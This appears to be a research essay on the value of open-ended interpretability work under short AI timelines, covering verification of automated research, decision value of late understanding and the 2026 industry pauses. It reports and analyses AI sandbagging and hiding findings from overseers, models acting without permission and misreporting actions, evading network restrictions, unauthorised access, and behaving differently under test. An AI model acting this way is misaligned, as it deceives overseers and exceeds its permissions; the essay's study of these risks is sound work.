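### How large a discount?

Two people have tried to put a number on how much short timelines reduce the value of slow research.

Charbel-Raphaël suggests a factor of about ten. He accepts that giving a future AI researcher a half-finished paper is better than giving it nothing, and asks what the half-finished paper cost. If powerful AI is months or a few years away, time spent on deep theory is time not spent on work that could reduce the risk sooner. He also suspects that researchers who already do long-term theory find the hand-off argument attractive because it lets them carry on. (This could well be true of some of them, but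 it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.)

His discount applies to agent foundations and similar long shots. He lists interpretability among the better uses of a researcher's time, along with monitoring and other practical work on current systems, so his factor of ten is not an estimate for interpretability as a whole. It applies to open-ended interpretability only to the extent that such work resembles deep theory with no immediate use.

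A reply to Heimersheim suggests that research that depends entirely on AI making a long series of steps much faster would deserve about a third as much priority if timelines were shorter than perhaps three years as it would if they were longer than ten. A long timeline allows years of work before the acceleration, while a short one provides only the acceleration. It is also uncertain how much of a head start the early work would give, and AI systems might become untrustworthy just as they become able to help.

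Neither number comes from a calculation. But their difference matters less than it seems to for someone who is unsure about timelines. Suppose a project would have a value of 1 if timelines were long, and there is an even chance that they are short. With a discount of three, its expected value is

½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ ≈ 0.67.

With a discount of ten, it is 0.55. For someone who is 90% sure that timelines are short, the two values are 0.40 and 0.19, which differ enough to change a decision. So most people who argue about the discount are also arguing about how confident to be in short timelines.

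A project that produces partial tools along the way should get a smaller discount than either figure, because only part of its value depends on AI finishing the research. Sparse autoencoders were used in a safety assessment within three years, although the understanding they were supposed to provide is still far off.

### Checking automated research

AI systems are improving fastest at work that is easy to check. In 2026, Redwood Research expected that by the end of the year AI would have an even chance of completing some programming tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy and cheap to verify and didn't need many new ideas. Explanations of neural networks are harder to check than programs that can be run against tests, because an explanation can be wrong without anything breaking.

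Checking could take up much of *h*. If a project takes a researcher five days, and checking somebody else's version takes one, then automating the project still leaves a day of human work, a fifth of the original time. People could save time by checking only a sample, which would work quite well for ordinary mistakes. If 2% of results are wrong and a person checks 50 at random, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one error and so learning that the system makes mistakes. But if a safety case depends on 1,000 results and one crucial result is wrong, checking 50 of them gives only a 5% chance of finding it.

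It can take an expert to notice that a result needs checking. Heimersheim tested whether sparse autoencoders do better than simply sorting activations into groups and replacing each activation with its group's average. The result at first seemed to count against autoencoders, but other researchers found errors when they tried to reproduce it. The main one was a difference in how people calculate the share of variation that a method fails to capture.

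For each activation, let *e* be the squared error of the reconstruction and *v* the squared distance from the average activation. One definition of the unexplained share is the total of *e* divided by the total of *v*. Another is the average of *e*/*v* across activations. For example, two activations with *v* = 1 and *v* = 9, and errors *e* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.9, have an unexplained share of 14% (1.4/10) by the first definition and 30% (the average of 50% and 10%) by the second. Heimersheim had calculated his figures by the first definition and compared them with published autoencoder figures that used the second. After the correction, sorting explained 72% to 87% of the variation, about the same as basic autoencoders and less than better ones. He now considers the result evidence neither for nor against autoencoders.

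Checking ought to work this way, but it depended on favourable conditions. Heimersheim had published his code, and the researcher who tried to reproduce his numbers already suspected that they were too strange, because an autoencoder should do at least as well as sorting. If agents produced a thousand such comparisons in a week, experts would have expectations about only a few and time to rerun even fewer.

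Other AI systems can do some of the checking, and the agent that Bai and colleagues used found most of the problems that human reviewers had found. But if the checker and the researcher are versions of the same model, they may overlook the same errors. Two independent checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%, but if they always miss the same errors, they would still miss 20%.

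The argument so far assumes that the AI systems doing the research are trying to get the right answer. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might not be. In interpretability, it would often be studying itself or a closely related model, and it would have the most reason to mislead people about the findings they care about most, such as whether the model is hiding something. It could do this without faking data, by running a slightly worse experiment and truthfully reporting that it found nothing. Most research fails anyway, so people would have trouble distinguishing this from bad luck. The reply to Heimersheim that suggests a discount of three mentions the danger that AI systems might deliberately underperform just when they could first be really useful.

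Mis-Understandings concludes from this that if AI help is coming soon, people should first find out whether an approach can work at all and develop ways to verify it, so that they can hand it over to AI safely. Some questions would be bad to hand over, including how to hide things from an AI and anything that is hard to explain or judge, because people should trust the good faith of AIs doing research less than that of human researchers. David Manheim, who works on AI policy and risk, agrees that the standard of evidence should be higher but thinks AI could still help with those questions.

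A good automatic test, one that wrong explanations fail, would make much of this easier because people wouldn't have to trust the agent or follow its reasoning. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes two such tests. To test descriptions of features, researchers use them to predict the model's activations, replace the real activations with the predictions, and measure how much worse the model performs. To test a circuit, they replace activations inside the model wherever the explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. If the model's performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

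Gao writes that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind that researchers can think of. He doesn't find this discouraging, because he sees plenty of room for improvement and thinks the field can progress by starting with weaker tests and gradually making them stricter. His work on sparse circuits uses a slightly stricter test than earlier work did, but not as strict as he would like.

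A score of zero is a bigger problem for automated research. An agent improves a method by trying variations and keeping the ones that score higher. If every variation scores zero, neither the agent nor its supervisor can use the scores to pick out the one closest to being right. They have to use a weaker metric, which a wrong explanation can satisfy more easily.

Heimersheim gives an example from work with one of his students. They pushed a model's activations in different directions and measured how it responded, hoping to recognise the directions that the model uses. On their scale, a score of 2 means that the model doesn't treat a direction as special. Directions that researchers already believed were meaningful scored about 2.3, which was promising. But when they had a computer search for the highest-scoring directions, it found pathological ones that exploited the measure. A large team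 of AI researchers would be very good at this kind of search.

AI agents could be easier than people to hold to stricter metrics. Gao complains that researchers have little reason to adopt such metrics, because a paper that does so can take much more work and look no more impressive than earlier ones. He thinks the field should reward rigour more. Agents don't need publications to keep their jobs, so people could instruct them to use the strictest metric on which any method scores above zero.

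Even a perfect score might not give people the understanding they want. One commenter on Gao's post argues that people probably can't fully understand a large model, because it has absorbed too much of the detail of the world. Answering one narrow question can be just as hard, since a person would have to establish that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Networks do contain such structure. When researchers remove one part, others sometimes compensate, which can make an important part look useless. The commenter still wants some people to pursue ambitious interpretability.

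A person can check a surprising prediction more easily than the analysis behind it. When OpenAI's researchers explained how a small model counts brackets, they predicted that it would fail on very long lists, and it did. An automated researcher could supply many predictions like this, and a person could test each one in minutes. A wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict failures that nobody had seen before. But a misaligned system could leave out any predictions that involve a particular mechanism, and a person could confirm a hundred others without learning about it.

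## What is understanding worth if it comes after the main deployment decisions?

Suppose automation doesn't shorten the wait enough, and a reliable way to read a model's internals arrives a year after the first transformative AI. It will be too late to change some decisions, but companies will still have many others to make, because they make most of their critical deployment decisions again with each new model.

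### Decisions a company can and can't take back

Understanding could inform at least five kinds of decision.

| Decision | Can the company reverse it? | Main cost of reversing it | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Yes, by stopping the run | Wasted computing power, and time lost to competitors | With each new model |
| Using a model inside the company | Yes, but not what the model has already done | Slower work | With each new model |
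| Releasing a model to the public | Yes, while the company runs it on its own computers | Lost revenue, and disruption for people who depend on it | With each new model |
| Publishing a model's weights | No, because anyone may hold a copy | | With each model the company publishes |
| Handing AI research to AI systems | Yes at first, but with growing difficulty | Slower progress, and work that people no longer understand | Each time the AI systems gain more authority |

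Internal use is riskier than it sounds. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI couldn't undo that access by stopping the models.

A company can withdraw a released model more easily than it can make up for lost time. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as quoted in the sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

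Late understanding is probably worth least for the decision to hand AI research over to AI systems. Amodei said in November that AI systems can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but that they may be able to soon. A company could always put people back in charge later, but by then AI systems might have designed several generations of models, and the people would be taking over methods they had never understood.

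In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and to let regulators block either step. Such rules would create more opportunities for an interpretability finding to change a decision.

### A finding has to change a choice

A finding has decision value only if it could change a choice that is still open. Economists define the value of information as

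(expected value of choosing after the finding) − (expected value of choosing without it).

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model. Over ten years, a safe model would bring benefits worth 10 units, and an unsafe one would do harm worth 40. Withholding the model is worth 0. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, releasing it has an expected value of

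0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5,

so the company releases it. With a perfect test, the company would release the model only if it was safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The test is therefore worth 4.

Releasing the model remains the better choice until the chance of harm reaches 20%. An interpretability result that raised the company's estimate from 10% to 15% would therefore be worth nothing for this decision, however much researchers learned from it about the model, though it might help with a later decision. Even a perfect test would be worth nothing here if it arrived after the company had released the model and could no longer withdraw it.

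The possibility of learning more later is a reason to delay choices that nobody can undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Building on the land destroys the chance to act on anything people later learn about its value. Arrow and Fisher concluded that a planner should count this lost chance against building, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks.

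Suppose that in the example the harms and benefits build up evenly over the ten years, and the perfect test will be ready in one year. If the company can't undo a release, waiting for the test is better than releasing now. Releasing now is worth 5, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because it loses a year of benefits but avoids all of the harm.

If the company can withdraw the model, it can release now, run the test in a year, and withdraw the model if it proves unsafe. That is worth

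0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6,

slightly more than waiting. The model and the test are the same in both cases, and only the ability to withdraw has changed the best choice. A company could therefore sensibly sell access to a model while it waits for better tools before publishing the weights.

This calculation depends on the harm being gradual. If an unsafe model would do most of its damage in the first month, a company that learns about the problem after a year gains very little from being able to withdraw the model.

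### How much lateness costs

Let *q* be the chance that an interpretability tool arrives in time for the decisions it is meant to inform, and *r* the share of its value that it keeps if it is late. Compared with a tool that is certain to arrive in time, its expected payoff is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

If understanding has a one-in-five chance of arriving in time, the expected payoff is 0.20 when late understanding is worthless, but 0.68 when it keeps 60% of its value. The table also gives the expected payoffs if faster research doubles that chance.

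| Chance of arriving in time | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| *q* = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Doubling *q* doubles the payoff if late work is worthless (*r* = 0), but adds only about 12% if *r* is 0.6. Each extra percentage point of *q* adds 1 − *r* points to the payoff, so speed matters less to someone who thinks late understanding keeps most of its value.

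The formula assumes that the tool eventually works. For research that may fail altogether, the result has to be multiplied by the chance of success. A single value of *r* is also a simplification, because a tool that is one month late is usually worth more than one that is ten years late. Faster research can raise *r* as well as *q* by making a late tool less late, so the table somewhat understates the benefit of speed.

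### What late understanding is good for

Even if an interpretability tool arrives after deployment, researchers can use it on models that people already rely on. If they find a dangerous tendency, the company has a reason to withdraw or restrict the model. Evidence from inside a model may be particularly useful when its behaviour has seemed safe, since the company would otherwise have little reason to give up the revenue.

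Researchers can also apply what they learn to later models, and many of these may come before the most dangerous one. In a comment on Vladimir Nesov's post about long-term research, David Manheim says that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could take a long time to arrive even if an early form of AGI comes soon. Understanding gained too late for the first AGI could then still come years before superintelligence. But Manheim adds that aligning AGI doesn't necessarily help with the risks of superintelligence, and understanding AGI may not help with them either.

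How much understanding carries over to later models depends partly on how similar they are to earlier ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks many fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. If these advances change how models compute, researchers might have to redo much of their work. Developers can limit this problem by refusing changes that would make models harder to examine. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses the effects of significant algorithmic advances on safety and monitoring before using them in training.

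Dependence on a deployed model also reduces the value of late findings about it. Suppose researchers find that a model will do 20 units of further harm, but hospitals and banks have reorganised around it and withdrawing it would do 30. The finding may be correct and important, but it no longer changes the choice. It would have changed the choice a few years earlier, when withdrawal would have done 5 units of harm.

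A misaligned AI could leave people with no choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was describing a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A company can't switch off copies of a model running on millions of other people's computers. Understanding such a system after it escaped might help people fight it, but would be worth far less than understanding it beforehand.

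These considerations give a rough way to estimate *r*. Suppose there will be four important models, with stakes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the tool arrives after the main decisions about the first two. Seven-tenths of the stakes remain. If half of the tool's usefulness carries over to the newer models, and there is a 60% chance that people can still correct AI systems by then, *r* is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21,

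plus whatever the tool can still do for the two older models.

If the stakes run the other way, from 4 down to 1, the same calculation gives 0.09. So the value of late understanding depends a lot on whether the earliest transformative systems settle most of what follows. None of these numbers is measured, and I would be suspicious of any real-world estimate of *r* given to two decimal places.

### The danger of being early

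An immature tool can do harm by arriving in time. Go back to the company with a model to release, but suppose that it now sees a 30% chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the company withholds it. Then researchers offer a test that passes every safe model but catches only a third of unsafe ones. If the company trusts the test completely and releases any model that passes, the expected value is

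0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = −1,

which is worse than having no test.

The damage comes from trusting the test too much. A company that knew how weak the test was would withhold even a model that passed, because that model would still have a 22% chance of being unsafe, which is above the 20% limit.

Today's interpretability tools are of roughly this kind. In the Mythos audit, for example, the autoencoder missed the grader, so a company using only that tool might have concluded that the model wasn't thinking about how it would be scored. Nobody knows how often these tools miss a real problem, and a company with a product to sell has a motive to assume that they rarely do. When estimating *q*, it therefore makes sense to count a tool as "in time" only if people also know how far they can trust it.

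### What the pauses of 2026 were based on

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, which gives a small test of whether interpretability influences such decisions.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping the model from giving up on difficult tasks and keeping it within its permissions. Testers can find these problems by comparing what the model did with what it was told to do and what it said it did.

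OpenAI's September training pause began with a different model, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline. On 20 September, it got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better precautions. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

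Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks during the summer. Its models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and it has slowed down further since. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its progress on safety was unsatisfactory. He said the company wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic paused the releases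 because it first wants to improve the classifiers that detect misuse.

The published reasons for all these decisions concern behaviour, security or misuse. None depends on a finding about a model's internals, so interpretability evidently wasn't needed to justify a pause. It may still have contributed in ways the companies haven't described, particularly at Anthropic, which routinely uses it in audits.

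Once OpenAI had seen GPT-6.1 Astra act without permission and misreport its actions, it had enough reason to shelve the model, and explaining the mechanism would have added little to that decision. Interpretability could help more with the harder decision that comes after OpenAI retrains the model and it behaves well in tests. The company then has to judge whether training removed the dishonesty or only taught the model to avoid it when somebody is checking. Good behaviour can't settle this by itself, which is why Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when that model kept recognising its tests.

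The need for such evidence will probably grow. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models become more aware of when people are testing or training them. If he is right, interpretability will matter more for deciding when it is safe to resume than it has for deciding when to stop.

The pauses are also some evidence about *r*. In a single autumn, the two companies delayed or stopped training, internal use and public release, so these decisions are easier to change than the idea of an unstoppable race suggests. But Anthropic's delays were short and voluntary. Evidence would be much stronger if a company gave up a profitable model that many people already depended on.

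### Buying time

Amodei has proposed two ways to make interpretability more likely to be ready in time. The first, from 2025, was for the United States to use part of any lead over China in AI to work on interpretability. He thought a lead of a year or two could decide whether his proposed scan for AI models essentially worked by the time AI became transformative. But if the two countries reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

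The lead now looks too small for this plan. Amodei said in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Using the whole lead would therefore provide a year at best. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, so there may be somewhat more time.

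By September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things he thinks would benefit from the extra time, along with testing and better-run operations.

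Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would not have made sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from them about those dangers. This argument is reasonable for alignment but weaker for open-ended interpretability, because researchers were already working on superposition and sparse autoencoders and could have used another year well.

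Extra time is valuable only if something useful is likely to arrive during it. In the release example with a 10% chance of harm, suppose the company can't undo a release and isn't sure the perfect test will be ready in a year. If no test arrives, the company releases the model anyway, with nine years of expected benefits left, worth 4.5. Waiting is then better than releasing immediately only if the test has more than about a 14% chance of arriving that year.

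How much an extra year or two raises *q* depends on how close the critical decisions are to when interpretability is likely to succeed. Suppose Amodei's scan is equally likely to arrive at any point between the start of 2030 and the start of 2035. If the critical decisions come at the start of 2031, the scan has a 20% chance of arriving in time. One extra year raises this to 40%, and two raise it to 60%. With *r* at 0.3, the two years increase the expected payoff from 0.44 to 0.72.

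If the critical decisions come at the start of 2028, a two-year industry slowdown would still leave no chance of having the full scan in time unless AI made the research much faster. It could still help researchers improve partial tools. A slowdown of this length would therefore help interpretability most on medium timelines.

The delays Anthropic has adopted are far shorter than a year. A six-week delay in the 2031 example would raise *q* by only about two percentage points. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that after self-improvement takes off, Claude will go through six more generations before AI reaches a critical level, in which case the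 waits would total 12 weeks.

Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Over six generations, this would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of his "extra year or two". The real delay would be shorter because companies could continue capabilities research with people and older models during each wait.

But the 14-day waiting period could help interpretability more than its length suggests, because Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work. During that time, researchers could use Anthropic's newest model to study neural networks but not to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. That line will be hard to draw for interpretability, since findings about how models work have also helped people build better ones.

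A company that pauses to work on safety doesn't necessarily use the time for interpretability. Mathur reports that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These are sensible uses of a six-week pause, particularly because nobody can take back stolen weights. But a company is unlikely to prioritize open-ended science in that time, because the research probably won't produce results before the pause ends.

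Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic might just have finished pre-training one set of models and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. It does believe Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could check such claims, but Mowshowitz says the AI companies aren't giving them the full employee-like access they promised.

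A longer slowdown would need agreement between companies and probably between governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China have since set up. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

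On 22 November, Pachocki proposed tying the slowdown to understanding instead of the calendar. Developers would commit to capability limits that they won't cross until their "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone, as quoted in Mint's *Explained*. If developers kept to such a limit, the required understanding would have to come before any decision to cross it, so *q* would in effect be 1 for everything beyond the limit.

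He would set the limits partly by log-perplexity, the average of −log *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. The score for OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. OpenAI expects more abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

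A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks the perplexity score would be a better basis for limits than computing power, because companies are getting more out of the same amount of computing. But Pachocki acknowledges that the score misses gains outside pre-training. A model can become much more capable by learning to reason step by step without its score improving, so a company could respect the limit and still build something far more dangerous. Microsoft's AI chief also says different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

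The milestone is even less clear than the limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But he doesn't specify what the successor would have to achieve, how anyone would measure it or who would verify the result, as International Business Times notes in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Interpretability researchers can't yet supply a good milestone themselves, because they haven't agreed on which test of an explanation is good enough.

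## Should interpretability researchers still do open-ended work if timelines may be short?

Interpretability researchers can't decide when AI companies slow down, but most have some say over what they work on next. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. In December 2025, it advised researchers to instead pick a problem that matters for making AGI go well and measure progress on it with a concrete task.

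### Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind asks a researcher to start from a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well if somebody reached it. One example is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them. Nobody can measure success on future models yet, so the researcher also picks a proxy task on a current one. The proxy is good enough if success on it would make the researcher more confident about the North Star. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" would fail this standard, because it would score well on a benchmark but miss strategic lies.

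In one project the team supervised, two researchers worked on misleading cues in training data, such as hints that the model is in training, which developers can't always remove. They set themselves a task in which every training example contained a cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. By testing their ideas on this task, they could see which ones to drop. Several failed before they succeeded by deleting the part of the activations that represented the unwanted concept.

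The team also lets researchers explore freely, without a task, for a fixed period. The target is two weeks. Preferably, they study real misbehaviour in a capable model rather than a toy network. Afterwards, they look for an objective test of what they found. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once or move on.

The test can have little to do with safety. Two other researchers compared a reasoning model, which works through problems step by step, with the base model it came from. The models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. The researchers guessed that the base model could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to reconsider. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the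 reasoning model's performance.

Short timelines are only one reason Nanda's team wants tight feedback on its research. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility of AGI in two to five years. But it would want tight feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with feedback makes more progress for the same effort. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that most research directions lead nowhere and researchers fool themselves easily, so they need feedback that quickly shows them when a direction is failing.

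The evidence for this is mostly the team's own experience, especially its disappointing year with sparse autoencoders. The NIH grants discussed earlier provide only slight support, since patents cited research from disease-targeted grants only a little more often than research from the others. (Having a target is also not quite the same as getting quick feedback.)

The Google DeepMind team claims only that the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on, will probably achieve more with task-directed work, which is a narrower conclusion than many replies suggest. The team accepts that basic science may produce larger rare successes, and that strict time limits may prevent some of them. Its members disagree about how much weight to give this possibility, but they agree that part of the field should do curiosity-driven work. They expect too many people to do it anyway, because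 researchers enjoy it.

### What a two-week check costs

Suppose that one research direction in 20 is good and that each takes 26 weeks to complete. A researcher who never drops a direction early then needs, on average, 520 weeks per success.

Another researcher checks each direction after two weeks and continues only if it looks promising, which is true of 60% of good directions and 10% of bad ones. The average direction takes five weeks and 3% of directions succeed, so each success takes about 167 weeks. This researcher abandons 40% of the good directions but is still three times as productive as the first. The check is worthwhile if more than about 17% of good directions look promising after two weeks.

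The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that every success is equally valuable. If the good directions that start slowly are more than about six times as valuable as the others, the first researcher does better. That ratio is plausible in a field where a few discoveries may provide most of the value.

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic, which did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, works more like the first researcher. Lindsey told Google DeepMind how the team works, for comparison. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful before then. The Sonnet work began when the team wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. "Get the model to misbehave more" would have been a poor target, because a researcher can easily hit it by damaging the model.

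Another of Lindsey's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was being the Assistant. This gave them their first concrete idea to test, such as whether holding the model at the Assistant end of that direction makes it harder to jailbreak. If they had insisted on a proxy task from the start, the project might have made no progress.

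Google DeepMind attributes this record to unusually good taste and to access. Lindsey's team is often among the first to look inside a new frontier model, so it has a high chance of finding something interesting. For this team, far more than one direction in 20 from the example above would be good. If half were good, the two-week check would make a researcher only 1.5 times as productive, and persisting would be justified if slow starters were worth only a little over twice as much as the others. Google DeepMind thinks that Lindsey's team has good reasons to relax the time limits but that most of its readers don't.

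### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

The dispute predates the December essay. In the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant had already asked whether a research approach needs a careful account of how it will help, or whether it is enough that the approach seems promising.

Richard Ngo thinks it is harmful to demand that researchers explain in advance how their work will be useful. Commenting on Google DeepMind's essay, he asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, and then trying to do so before they had come up with them. He then asks readers to imagine that both men considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. In Ngo's view, the most important breakthroughs almost never have a foreseeable use, and people who keep asking about impact and practical benefits are less likely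 to make them. A field that lost discoveries this way would have trouble noticing, because nobody can list the discoveries it failed to make.

Two famous successes don't show that curiosity-driven research usually succeeds, but Ngo also makes an argument specific to AI. He distinguishes engineering approaches to making models safer from scientific ones, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let researchers know in advance that a solution works. He thinks engineering would need luck to reduce the risk and can easily do harm as well. He considers mechanistic interpretability one of only about two parts of AI safety that are robustly good. He worries that researchers doing pragmatic interpretability will set out to do engineering but mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

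Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the approaches Ngo distrusts. He thinks several of them, including monitoring the reasoning that models write out and studying how reasoning models work, could prevent a catastrophe, even if no one can tell beforehand that they will. He also pointed out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much ordinary academic science.

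Shah was surprised that Ngo puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 50%. If the outcome could go either way, Shah argued, many modest improvements should be able to change it, so it is odd to think both that catastrophe is avoidable and that engineering hardly helps. Earlier in the exchange, Ngo had claimed only that engineering approaches don't reliably improve things, and Shah had replied that he would say the same of almost any approach.

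Shah makes the stronger case on whether task-directed work is worth doing, but he doesn't show, or try to show, that the field would lose little by giving up open-ended work. Ngo's claim that interpretability is robustly good also looks doubtful, because people have used its findings to build more capable models. Another commenter asks whether open-ended curiosity led to dangerous AI. Ngo replies that early AI researchers wanted to understand cognition, but the field set that goal aside when it began scaling up deep learning to improve its metrics.

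David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, defended curiosity at a conference workshop that same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who made spectacles from fine glass around 1600. Galileo ground Murano glass into telescope lenses. He first showed the Venetian Senate that his telescope could spot distant ships, which was clearly useful to the military, and then used it to observe the sky for no military purpose.

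A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story supports open-ended work that uses a new instrument to study an old and important question. Galileo is also a poor example of someone who needed a decade without results, because he built his first telescope within days of hearing about the Dutch one and was sketching the moon by the end of the year.

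Bau differs from Google DeepMind mainly in his goals. AI gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart, and he would like researchers to use it to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. He also thinks the field does too little to help people learn what AI systems know. Google DeepMind accepts that a researcher with scientific goals needs a North Star less, but it would still want objective tests. A deadline matters much less to such a researcher, because learning what thinking is would be almost as valuable after a release decision as before it, provided humanity survives.

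### Will quick methods last?

Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that deep understanding is more likely to stay useful as AI changes. He compares quick methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs, which reveals a little at a time and may give a misleading overall picture. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger can discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao hopes mechanistic understanding will do the same for questions that are hard to settle from behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming against its developers.

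He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Researchers can't tell when a safety method will stop working if they don't know why it works, and understanding it gives them a better chance of spotting in advance which changes to a model would break it. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

A commenter on his essay describes one way this could happen. If developers use a probe to find bad behaviour and keep changing the model until the probe detects none, they also select for models whose bad behaviour the probe misses. Ambitious interpretability might let them find and correct the cause instead. This is a good reason to distrust a probe that detects nothing, but nobody has yet shown that deeper methods can correct the causes in a frontier model.

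There is a little evidence that understanding carries over between models. OpenAI worked out how a small model counts brackets and used this to correctly predict errors in ordinary models, and superposition has remained relevant for years across different model designs. But Google DeepMind notes that much of what interpretability researchers do doesn't carry over well either. It also expects that, if timelines are short, the first truly dangerous systems will look roughly like current language models. If so, Gao's argument is weaker on short timelines, because models will have had less time to change. The argument would be somewhat stronger if pre-training changes a lot in 2027, as OpenAI's chief scientist thinks it could.

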